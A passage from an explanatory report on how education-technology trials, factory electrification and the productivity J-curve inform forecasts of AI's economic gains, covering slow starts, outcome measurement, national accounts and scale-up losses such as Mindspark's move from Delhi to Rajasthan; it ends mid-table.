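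Cho and colleagues propose that economic models represent a firm's organisation as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its AI expertise. The number is the product of two scores, one for how well the firm's structure connects AI specialists with the people doing the work, and one for how well its incentives encourage fair use. A firm that scored 0.7 on both would use about half of its expertise. They do not estimate either score for any firm. Because the number cannot exceed 1, organisation can only reduce what a firm gets from AI, whereas in the computer studies better organisation raised what the technology could do.

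The two-by-two table gives forecasters a simpler way to allow for missing inputs:

average gain = share with the input × gain with it + share without × gain without it

In a hypothetical example, software adds 0.30 SD in schools with a supervisor and 0.05 SD in schools without one. If a quarter of schools have a supervisor, the average gain is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.11 SD. A forecaster who applied the 0.30 SD from a trial in well-staffed schools to every school would predict a gain nearly three times too large.

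A forecast should not count the same shortage of support twice. In Uttar Pradesh, extra staff raised practice more than sixfold but raised the skills pupils mastered per hour by only about 50%. A forecaster who starts from the hours people spend using AI has already allowed for most of the missing support, and should reduce the estimated saving only for the benefit users lose in each hour.

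## Tell a slow start from a failure

A school can have the software, staff and timetable in place and still see no gain after a year. Its teachers may still be learning to use the tool, in which case the second year will be better, or the tool may never do much for its pupils. A firm that has paid for AI and sees no gain yet faces the same uncertainty, as does a forecaster deciding whether to count that firm.

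### What teachers do with a new tool

Larry Cuban, a historian of education at Stanford, studied how American teachers used film, radio and television in *Teachers and Machines* (1986). Teachers took up whatever fitted the lessons they already gave and mostly ignored the rest. Cuban thought this reasonable, because a teacher with thirty pupils and a fixed timetable needs reliable, flexible equipment, and a textbook is more of both than a film projector. For *Oversold and Underused* (2001), he studied schools in Silicon Valley that had plenty of computers. Most teachers there used them occasionally or never, and most of the regular users taught much as they had before.

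In *Tinkering toward Utopia* (1995), Cuban and David Tyack, another Stanford historian, use "grammar of schooling" to mean the arrangements that hardly ever change, such as classes sorted by age, separate subjects and one teacher to a room. Reforms that leave these arrangements alone tend to last. Schools drop the others or reshape them until they fit. If schools only reshape a new tool to fit, waiting won't help, because the tool will do the same thing in its fifth year as in its first.

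In the 1970s, Paul Berman and Milbrey McLaughlin of the RAND Corporation surveyed 293 school projects funded by the US government. Some projects never really started. In others, teachers altered the project to suit their habits and changed nothing else. In the successful ones, teachers changed both the project and their own teaching, which Berman and McLaughlin called mutual adaptation. The staff of these projects had usually written some of their own materials, met regularly and had help throughout the year instead of a few days' training at the start. A head teacher can check for all of these within a term, long before test scores arrive.

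### An algebra course that improved in its second year

Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, the course that had shown no gain in the US government's software trial, later had a longer trial. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, gave RAND $6 million for it in 2007. John Pane and colleagues at RAND put about 150 middle and high schools in seven states into pairs of similar schools, then randomly assigned one school in each pair to use Cognitive Tutor for two years and the other to keep its existing algebra course. About 17,000 pupils took part, according to EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013).

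Cognitive Tutor Algebra I made no detectable difference in its first year. In the second, it raised high school pupils' scores by roughly 0.2 SD, enough to move the median pupil up about eight percentile points. That gain is at the top of the usual range for mathematics software. Middle schools had a similar gain, but the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The second year's pupils were a new group taking algebra for the first time, so the improvement came from something the schools did differently, not from longer exposure. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016), a US government review, gave the high school results its top rating for research design.

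A likely explanation for the better results in the second year is that teachers had learned how to run the course. However, they were not keeping more closely to its design, which required pupils to master each section before moving on. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) used the software's logs to show that pupils often moved on without doing so, and did it more in the second year. Teachers were evidently fitting the software to their own timetables. But pupils whom teachers moved on early also seemed to score lower, so moving them on early probably did not cause the gain.

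Second-year results from other trials have been less encouraging. The government's trial showed no consistent improvement. The Khanmigo trial had stronger results in its second year, but it also had nearly twice as much practice, so experience may explain little of the improvement.

### Internet and laptops in Peruvian schools

More than 11,000 Peruvian primary schools got their first internet connection between 2007 and 2020. *Dynamic Impacts of School-based Internet Access on Student Learning* (Kho, Lakdawala and Nakasone, 2021) compares second-graders' scores in the same school before and after it connected, using data on 2.3 million pupils tested between 2007 and 2016. It uses schools that connected later, or not at all, to account for other changes in scores over the same period.

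| Time since the school connected | Gain in mathematics | Gain in reading |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 0.028 SD | 0.018 SD |
| Fifth year | 0.111 SD | 0.063 SD |
| Sixth year and later | 0.143 SD | 0.078 SD |

Each year's pupils were new, so here too the improvement came from the schools. By the fifth year, connected schools were 30 per cent more likely to have a teacher with formal computer training than before they connected, and pupils' reported internet use was 50 per cent higher. In the published version, Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho (2023) warn that short-run estimates alone would have led to different conclusions.

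Most trials would have missed the internet's first-year gain. In the first trial of Peru's laptops, the standard error was 0.055 SD, twice the internet's first-year effect on mathematics. A slow success and a complete failure would therefore both usually produce a result of "no significant effect" after a year or so.

The laptops' effects, however, did not improve even after years. Research design may be one reason for the contrast. A lottery assigned the laptops, whereas the government chose which schools to connect to the internet, giving priority to large ones and requiring electricity and a secure computer room. Kho and colleagues adjusted for size and equipment and found no upward trend in scores before connection. But scores could still have started to improve for another reason at about the same time, for example under an energetic new head teacher who also pushed for the connection.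 The fifth-year figure also comes only from schools that connected early, because the test data stop in 2016.

Cueto and colleagues suggest that internet access may add something that a laptop alone cannot, but they also mention differences in setting and method. The laptop result is more certain than the internet result, which makes gradual growth likely but doesn't establish its size.

Slow growth in gains matters to any forecast with an end date. In Peru, the first-year gain in mathematics was a quarter of the fifth-year gain. Suppose that a firm's gain from AI grows in a straight line, from a quarter of the full gain in its first year to all of it in its fifth, and that equal numbers of firms adopt AI each year. At the end of the fifth year, the average adopter has reached 63 per cent of the full gain. A forecaster who multiplied the share of firms using AI by the full gain would overestimate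 the total by about 60 per cent. Firms may well adapt faster than rural primary schools, which would make the overestimate smaller.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that measured productivity is too low when firms first adopt a major technology and too high later. Adopting firms also invest in new procedures, retrained staff and reorganised departments, which accountants do not record as assets. Staff time spent on this work reduces the output that statisticians count. Later the new procedures raise output, and because nobody recorded them as an input, the increase looks like a large gain in efficiency.

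Imagine a firm with 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. This costs the firm $1 million a year in lost output, and the new procedures are worth what they cost. The ten then return to their normal work, and the procedures add $400,000 a year to output, a 20 per cent return on the $2 million invested.

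| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff serving customers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Recorded output | $10m | $9m | $10.4m |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | $1m | 0 |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |

Recorded productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises to 4 per cent above its starting point. If statisticians counted the procedures as output when the staff made them and as capital afterwards, they would find no change in TFP at any stage. The firm made a good investment that its accounts did not include.

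For a whole economy, the size of the error in a given year is:

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth = unrecorded investment as a share of output × (growth of investment in the technology − growth of the capital stock)

The second term explains the shape of the curve. Early on, investment in a new technology grows much faster than the capital stock, so measured growth is too low. When investment slows, the error changes sign, and it disappears once both grow at the same rate. Syverson (2022) gave an example for Australia in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*. If each dollar of the country's $1.9 billion AI investment came with $5 of unrecorded investment, the missing output was about 0.4 per cent of GDP. He expected AI investment to grow by 24 per cent a year. With capital growing at, say, 3 per cent, the formula gives an error of 0.09 points of TFP growth a year. That would hide all of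 Acemoglu's forecast gain of 0.07 points, but only a small part of Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

### Electric motors in factories

The best-known case of a slow start is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David compared with the arrival of computers. By 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries.

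For most of the slow period, factory owners fitted electric motors into factories designed for steam, much as Cuban's teachers fitted computers into old lessons. A steam engine had driven every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Under the "group drive" system, each electric motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Staff could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

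Learning explains only part of the delay. Owners had serviceable buildings designed for steam or water power, and scrapping them early would have lost money. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The productivity surge of the 1920s also had causes besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages rose 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices in a decade, and firms began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright argue that technology alone does not adequately explain the surge. A forecaster who expects AI to repeat the 1920s is therefore also assuming some equivalent of these other changes.

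Office workers can use AI on the computers they already have, so firms don't need to build new factories for it, which should shorten the wait for productivity gains. The closest equivalents to the old factory buildings are job descriptions, contracts and approval rules. A firm can change these more cheaply than a building, though often not quickly.

Economists chose electricity as their example because they know it paid off. Edison was selling electric power from his Pearl Street station in the early 1880s and promoting film for schools by 1911. In 1900 an observer could have said that electricity in factories needed more time, and in 1925 Edison said much the same about film in schools. A reference class of steam, electricity and computers will make every slow start look promising because it leaves out film projectors and PLATO.

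### Factories that adopted AI

*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8 per cent of American manufacturing plants used some form of AI in 2021, such as machine vision for quality control or software that predicts breakdowns. The survey predates the spread of generative AI.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared about 28,500 plants in 2021. After allowing for size, industry, equipment and management, they found that plants one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use had 1.3 per cent lower TFP. They also followed about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and found a productivity loss of about 2 per cent for the same difference in AI use.

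The third method, which used plant managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was holding them back, estimated a loss of 44 per cent. Plants without that problem used more AI, so comparing the two groups shows AI's effect if expertise affects productivity only through AI. That assumption may not hold, because managers who feel sure of their AI skills may differ in other ways too. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise, about 3 per cent of the sample, and its margin of error runs from a loss of about 13 per cent to one of 65. The 44 per cent figure is less informative than the fact that all three methods found a loss.

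These losses were real and went beyond the accounting error in the J-curve model. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old, which gave up routines that had worked, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. McElheran and colleagues estimate that abandoning such routines explains about half of the loss at older plants.

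The evidence for a recovery is weaker than the evidence for the dip. Among firms that survived until 2021, those one standard deviation higher in AI use in 2017 had about 0.8 per cent more employment growth over the next four years, 0.5 per cent more revenue growth and 0.3 per cent more growth in revenue per worker. The gain in revenue per worker is far smaller than the earlier loss of about 2 per cent, although the two figures use different measures of productivity. Younger firms did better. The comparison omits firms that closed, and McElheran and colleagues say that their longer-term estimates are probably too favourable. The evidence for the dip comes from manufacturing, where a mistake on one line can hold up the others.

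### Signs that appear before the results

Test scores and profits arrive late and are a poor way to tell a slow start from a failure, so it helps to look at what people do with the technology. In these cases, the slow starts and the failures diverged in use and routines well before anyone could have been sure of the outcome.

| Sign | Where effects grew | Where they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Use per person | Pupils' internet use in Peru rose by 50 per cent in five years | Average use of first-grade reading software in the US trial fell by more than half in the second year |
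| Routines | Connected schools in Peru gradually hired teachers with computer training | After four years, Peruvian teachers with laptops used computers in class little more than others did |

A rollout is off to a slow start, rather than failing, only if use rises among people who already have the technology, since total use can grow just because more people receive it. Changed routines are a good sign only if the new ones work better, as the older factories show.

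A third sign is whether the cost of support falls. If teachers are still learning, a school should need less help each year to get the same amount of practice. If it keeps needing as much help, that help is a complementary input and belongs in the permanent budget. School trials seldom last long enough to settle this. The one in Uttar Pradesh ran for 31 weeks, too short to show whether pupils would have kept practising once their lab-in-charge came less often. In Texas, teachers new to Khan Academy were no less likely than experienced ones to get their pupils to 35 minutes a week, which suggests that inexperience was not why some teachers fell short.

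A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these signs are worth. Suppose that 30 per cent of programmes eventually pay off. Of these, 70 per cent show nothing in the first year, compared with 95 per cent of the failures. After a blank first year, the chance that a programme will pay off is:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.24

The disappointing result lowered the chance of eventual success only from 30 per cent to 24. Now suppose that use rises in 80 per cent of the slow successes and 40 per cent of the failures, and falls in the rest. The chance then goes up to 39 per cent if use rises and drops to about 10 if it falls. On these assumptions, a buyer learns more from the trend in use than from the first year's test scores.

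### When waiting becomes an excuse

Anyone whose predicted result hasn't appeared can ask for more time, as Edison did for film. Critics of the J-curve can reasonably object that it fits any disappointing figure, because it predicts low productivity now and high productivity later.

The theory is harder to abuse in its mathematical form because it requires investment in the technology to be growing faster than the capital stock, which statisticians can check. In Syverson's estimates, each dollar that firms spend on research and development seems to come with about another dollar of unrecorded investment, yet the error in TFP growth is small because spending has been steady for decades.

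Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the theory could explain away the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) calculate that counting the unrecorded investment that came with computers and software would put TFP 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017. But Syverson concluded that this mismeasurement did not explain the slowdown, because the adjusted figures show an even larger one.

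The weak point is that nobody observes the size of the unrecorded investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices, using how much more investors pay for a company than its recorded assets are worth. One earlier study estimated that each dollar of computers goes with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4, and Syverson also shows results for values as low as $2. If investors overvalue AI companies, the method will produce estimates of hidden assets that do not exist. Using it to defend a high forecast during a stock market boom would be close to circular.

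A longer wait also means that the eventual gain must be larger to earn the same return. In the example above, the firm gave up $2 million and needed an extra $400,000 a year to earn 20 per cent. If the redesign took five years, the firm would have given up $5 million and would need an extra $1 million a year, so recorded output would have to rise 10 per cent above its starting point instead of 4 per cent. Someone who defends a late result should therefore raise the forecast of the eventual gain or accept that the investment was worse than it first seemed.

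For AI, one figure to watch is the time saved per hour of use. American workers' own estimates come to about 0.35 hours saved per hour of generative AI use in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.40 in August, a difference too small to mean much. If workers and firms are still learning, the ratio should rise over the next few years. If it stays near 0.4 while more people start using AI, experience is adding little, and any further gain will have to come from wider use or better models.

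## Check what the outcome measure can detect

American workers estimate that they save about 0.4 hours per hour of AI use, but this is a guess because nobody timed them with and without it. Test scores can also mislead school evaluators. A test that closely follows a program's exercises can show a large gain where a general exam shows almost none, and a trial with too few schools can miss a real gain. National accounts, which economists will use to judge AI forecasts, can miss better teaching altogether.

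### Who wrote the test and who paid for the trial

Cheung and Slavin (2016), in *How methodological features affect effect sizes in education*, compared 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes. Effects were about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, on tests written by the experimenters as on independent tests, and in published articles as in unpublished studies.

The same programme looks better when its developer runs or pays for the study. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, used American government records of evaluations and found effects 1.7 times as large in developers' studies as in independent studies of the same programme. At that ratio, an effect of 0.20 SD in a developer's study would be about 0.12 SD in an independent one. The researchers could not establish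 the reason, but found some evidence that developers are more likely to leave disappointing results unpublished.

These features often occur together, so a forecaster can't simply halve an effect once for each. It is safer to look at trials that avoid all of them. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) collected 141 randomised trials with 1.2 million pupils. Two funders, one British and one American, had commissioned the trials from independent evaluators and published every result. The average effect was 0.06 SD, compared with 0.40 in a well-known synthesis of more than 800 earlier reviews, many of which covered weaker studies.

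Even these trials often failed to settle whether a programme worked. Funders usually assign whole schools or classes, and pupils in the same school resemble each other, so a trial of 2,000 pupils provides less information than if each pupil had been assigned individually. The average margin of error was about 0.15 SD either way. If a programme's true effect was 0.06 SD, the average trial had a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged that 23 per cent of the trials supported a gain, 38 per cent supported no effect and 40 per cent could not distinguish between the two.

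A general exam can also hide real learning. Suppose a program teaches fractions, and its users get 75 per cent of fraction questions right instead of 50. On a fractions test with 20 questions, they get five more right. On a general exam with 40 questions, only four of them on fractions, they get one more right. If the standard deviation is five questions on the fractions test and eight on the general exam, the same learning produces an effect size of 1 SD on the first and 0.125 SD on the second. Mindspark, the Indian after-school programme, raised scores on its researchers' tests but not on school exams. A buyer should therefore ask for the result on the exam that matters to the school, and treat the narrower test as evidence that pupils learned what the program taught.

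### What pupils can do without the help

AI tools complicate testing further because they can do an exercise for pupils as well as help them learn from it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. GPT Base worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints but not answers.

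The researchers assigned whole classes to one of the tutors or to a control group that had only textbooks and notes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then everyone sat a closed-book exam with similar questions and no help. The table compares each tutor group's marks with the control group's, with effect sizes in brackets.

| | Practice, with the tutor's help | Exam, without help |
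|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher marks (0.48 SD) | 17% lower marks (−0.19 SD) |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher marks (1.26 SD) | No significant difference (−0.01 SD) |

GPT Tutor produced no gain on the exam, though it avoided the harm that GPT Base caused. Someone who saw only the practice marks would conclude that GPT Tutor had come more than halfway to Bloom's two sigma.

The preprint, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives a likely explanation for that harm. Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" It answered correctly only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that its mistakes mattered less than pupils' reliance on it. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but that would not help a pupil who copies the answer to learn. Pupils also misjudged their own learning. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less,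 and the GPT Tutor group thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

The exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't show whether the harm lasted. A working paper covers 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), it found that generative AI raised homework scores by 18 per cent and cut homework time by about a third, while closed-book exam scores fell by 20 per cent.

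However, AI does not always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 SD higher on a test, and the gain lasted at least a week. They spent proportionally more time looking for information and less writing, which may be why they learned more.

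For most productivity forecasts, performance with AI is the right measure, since office workers will continue to have access to it. Performance without it matters when a firm relies on staff to catch the AI's mistakes or expects junior staff to become experts. A trial that lasts a few weeks and measures only assisted work will show the time saved but not any loss of skill.

### How much time programmers save

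METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has tested whether people can judge how much time AI saves them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

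The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent. Their tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Outside economists and machine-learning researchers had also wrongly predicted savings, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The trial was small, and Becker and colleagues stress that the slowdown may be specific to their setting. The programmers knew their code very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. The tools dated from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since.

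Still, the result raises doubts about the studies that found large savings. In the trial behind the 56 per cent gain that Aghion and Bunel included and Acemoglu left out, programmers wrote a very simple web server. Becker and colleagues point out that most programming is not like that, and that the AI's training data probably contained many similar examples. Other studies counted lines of code or submitted changes, both of which AI can increase without more work getting done. These measures have the same weakness as tests that developers write around their own products.

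METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, probably had the opposite bias. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both margins of error include zero, so chance could explain either result.

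According to METR (2026), these figures probably understate the gain, because the programmers who expected most from AI did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.

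A newer study design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

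Even an accurate measure of time saved can exaggerate the benefit. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for extra jobs that are now quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. The sample is weak, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

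Measuring results directly avoids having to ask people about their time, but someone still has to choose which results to count. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate was about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up at least one company's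 research, but doesn't show precisely how much.

These studies are a reason for caution about American workers' estimate that AI saves 2.1 per cent of all working hours. METR notes that surveys have tended to report larger gains than experiments, though most of the experiments tested older models, so some of the difference may be due to improvements in AI. Most workers are not expert programmers working on familiar code, so the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to how much time they save. The estimate also leaves out the gains of people who use AI to do better work in the same time.

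### What teachers do with the time they save

Surveys of teachers also report larger time savings than trials. Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025) cites an American survey in which teachers who used AI monthly said it saved them 2.9 hours a week, or about 7 per cent of a 40-hour week. In a British trial, science teachers who used ChatGPT to plan lessons saved about 25 minutes a week, or about 1 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covered worksheets, tests and administration as well as planning, and the trial used an early version of ChatGPT.

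The British teachers said they used the saved time for other lessons and teaching tasks, or to reduce their workload. A lighter workload benefits teachers and may persuade some to stay in the job. But if a teacher goes home 25 minutes earlier, the school gets the same teaching for the same salary. Bellwether advises deciding in advance what the time is for, then measuring whether lessons, pupils' results or staff retention improve.

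The quality of lessons can also fall. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools an AI assistant for preparing lessons. The trial lasted ten weeks and involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Pupils whose teachers had the assistant were 0.11 SD less motivated. Average exam results did not change, but results fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial.

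The researchers did not watch lessons or study the materials, so they can only guess at the reason. Alp Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI produces and weaker ones use it as it is. The control teachers could also use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of this assistant, not of AI in general. A survey of hours saved would not have detected any of this.

### How national accounts value a school

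Even if teachers used the time to teach better, GDP might not rise. Statisticians measure the output of most goods and services by taking what customers paid and adjusting for changes in price. Public schools don't sell their lessons, so statisticians need another method.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, values public schooling at what it costs to provide, including staff pay, supplies and wear on buildings and equipment. Measured output therefore rises and falls with the resources used, and measured productivity hardly changes however much pupils learn.

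The UK's Office for National Statistics measures education output mainly by counting pupils, adjusting for attendance and giving more weight to more expensive kinds of schooling. Its separate statistics on public service productivity also adjust for quality, partly by using exam results.

Suppose that a school has 100 pupils and ten teachers, and that teachers are its only cost. It could use AI to raise exam results by 5 per cent with the same staff, or to get the same results with nine teachers. Recorded productivity would change as follows:

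| Method | Better results, same staff | Same results, one teacher fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the school | No change | No change, because output and staff both fall by 10% |
| Number of pupils | No change | Up 11% |
| Number of pupils, adjusted for exam results | Up 5% | Up 11% |

The choice of method also affects estimates of past productivity. American schools have hired more teachers per pupil since 1990. When statisticians value output at cost, the extra teachers count as extra output. If they counted pupils instead, the same hiring would appear as a fall in productivity.

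Counting pupils also has problems. When schools closed in 2020, British statisticians recorded a large fall in education output, which is one reason British GDP appeared to fall further than that of many other countries. Adjusting for exam results brings back all the difficulties of tests, and measured productivity rises if examiners mark more generously.

Police forces, courts, the armed forces and government offices are even harder to measure, and both countries have mostly valued them by their inputs. Britain measures health care by counting treatments, so preventing illness can make a hospital look less productive. Firms that sell advice, such as law firms and consultancies, charge prices, but statisticians can't easily tell whether this year's advice is better than last year's.

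Valuing government work at cost makes only a modest difference to a forecast of American GDP, because government produces a little over a tenth of it. If AI's gains were spread evenly and GDP counted none of those in government, Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year would appear as about 0.6. Teachers or officials who moved to private firms would still add to recorded output there, and better-taught pupils may eventually be more productive workers. So this gap in the accounts can't explain why a forecast turns out several times too high. America's headline labour productivity figure covers only businesses outside farming, so it leaves out public schools.

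The error in the productivity J-curve reverses once investment slows, but this one will last for as long as statisticians value schools at cost.

### Questions to ask about a claimed gain

- Who chose the test or other measure, and who paid for the study?
- Did a lottery decide who got the technology, and how large a gain could the trial have missed?
- Did people have the technology's help when researchers measured the result, and will they have it when the result matters?
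- Did anyone time the work, or did users estimate the saving themselves?
- Which people or tasks dropped out because nobody wanted to work without the technology?
- What did people do with the time they saved, and was the work as good?
- Would the gain show up in the statistic that the forecast names?

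## Discount pilot results for wider deployment

Even a well-run trial with a fair test can lead forecasters to expect too much, because a rollout often lacks the trial's volunteers, extra staff and close attention. The resulting fall in effect is the scale-up loss. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) gives several examples. In one trial, letters and reminders raised the number of Americans claiming a tax credit for low earners, but larger trials with more typical people found no effect. A cheaper version of a successful literacy programme left pupils worse off.

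The loss differs too much between programmes for forecasters to subtract a standard percentage, so it helps to follow one product from a small trial to a large one. Mindspark, the Indian exercise software, has had randomised trials at both stages, and two economists helped run both.

### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

The small trial, reported in *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2016), recruited 619 pupils from public middle schools in Delhi. A lottery gave about half of them a voucher for an after-school centre that ran 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session on Mindspark, software that adjusts its exercises to each pupil's level, and half with a teaching assistant in groups of 12 to 15. After four and a half months, voucher winners scored 0.37 SD higher than the control group in mathematics and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi, although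 they attended only 58 per cent of sessions on average. Another programme in Delhi offered more after-school teaching without the software and did not raise scores, so Mindspark probably produced most of the gain.

The second trial used Mindspark during the regular school day in Rajasthan, a state of about 84 million people. A lottery chose 40 of 80 public schools to get a computer lab and a lab-in-charge. The lab-in-charge, a post like the one in Uttar Pradesh, earned about $150 a month, looked after the laptops and helped pupils log in, but did not teach. Each class had six lab periods a week. If there were too few laptops, two pupils shared one.

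| | Delhi | Rajasthan |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils offered Mindspark | 314 | About 6,500 |
| Who took part | Middle-school pupils who had applied | Everyone in grades 1 to 8 |
| Who ran it | Dedicated centres with teaching assistants | Public schools with their own teachers and a lab-in-charge |
| Time | Added after school | Took the place of a quarter to a half of mathematics and Hindi lessons |
| Cost per pupil per year | $180 | $41 in the first year |
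| Mathematics gain after 4 to 5 months | 0.37 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Hindi gain after 4 to 5 months | 0.23 SD | 0.11 SD |

Over a similar period, the Rajasthan version produced about 40 per cent of the Delhi gain in mathematics and about half of it in Hindi. After 18 months, the Rajasthan gains had grown to 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi. Pupils forget some of what they learn, and the researchers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of a gain in test scores lasts from one year to the next. Comparing 0.22 SD in 18 months with Delhi's 0.37 SD in four and a half would therefore overstate the loss, putting the fall in gains per month of teaching at about 85 per cent.

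The two trials differed in all five ways listed in the upper part of the table, so they cannot show how much each difference contributed to the loss. Fewer hours probably explain some of it. At 58 per cent attendance, Delhi pupils got about five hours a week on top of school, while the Rajasthan timetable allowed less than four, and those replaced lessons. Selection by ability or income probably explains little, since gains in Rajasthan were similar for strong and weak pupils and for richer and poorer ones. Delhi's volunteers may still have been keener, but neither trial measured motivation.

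### The school exams

The researchers measured the Rajasthan gains with tests they designed to cover a wide range of ability, using questions from outside Mindspark. Mindspark had no significant effect on official exam scores in grades 5 and 8, and the estimates were slightly negative.

The likely reason is that pupils were years behind the curriculum. The average eighth-grader was working at fourth-grade level in mathematics, and classmates ranged from second-grade to eighth-grade level. Mindspark gave pupils work they could do, so more than 97 per cent of the mathematics questions that eighth-graders saw in the second year were below their grade. The exams tested eighth-grade work. Mindspark had also replaced lessons that taught this work, so Muralidharan and Singh consider it a good result in itself that pupils did no worse on the exams.

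Both measures are reasonable, but they support different conclusions about productivity. Spending on laptops and staff did not increase the number of pupils who passed the grade 8 exam, but it was good value as a way to teach pupils to divide.

### Smaller gains at a lower cost

Pupils in the Rajasthan control group gained 0.47 SD in mathematics and 0.31 SD in Hindi over the 18 months. Mindspark added 0.22 and 0.20 SD, about half and two-thirds of what ordinary schooling achieved in the same time. The researchers describe this as a 50 to 66 per cent rise in the productivity of school time. Those percentages are high partly because pupils learned little in ordinary lessons.

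Middle schools also gave the two subjects about a quarter more time, mostly taken from other subjects. But the gains were nearly the same in classes whose total hours matched those of the paired control school, so the extra time does not explain the gains.

Learning gain per hour of school is like labour productivity, because it leaves out the cost of the equipment. Including that cost gives a measure closer to total factor productivity (TFP). Muralidharan and Singh estimate how much the programme added to spending on the two subjects. The last column below is the rise in learning divided by the rise in spending.

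| | Extra spending | Extra learning | Extra learning per dollar of total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school, mathematics | 27% | 100% | 57% |
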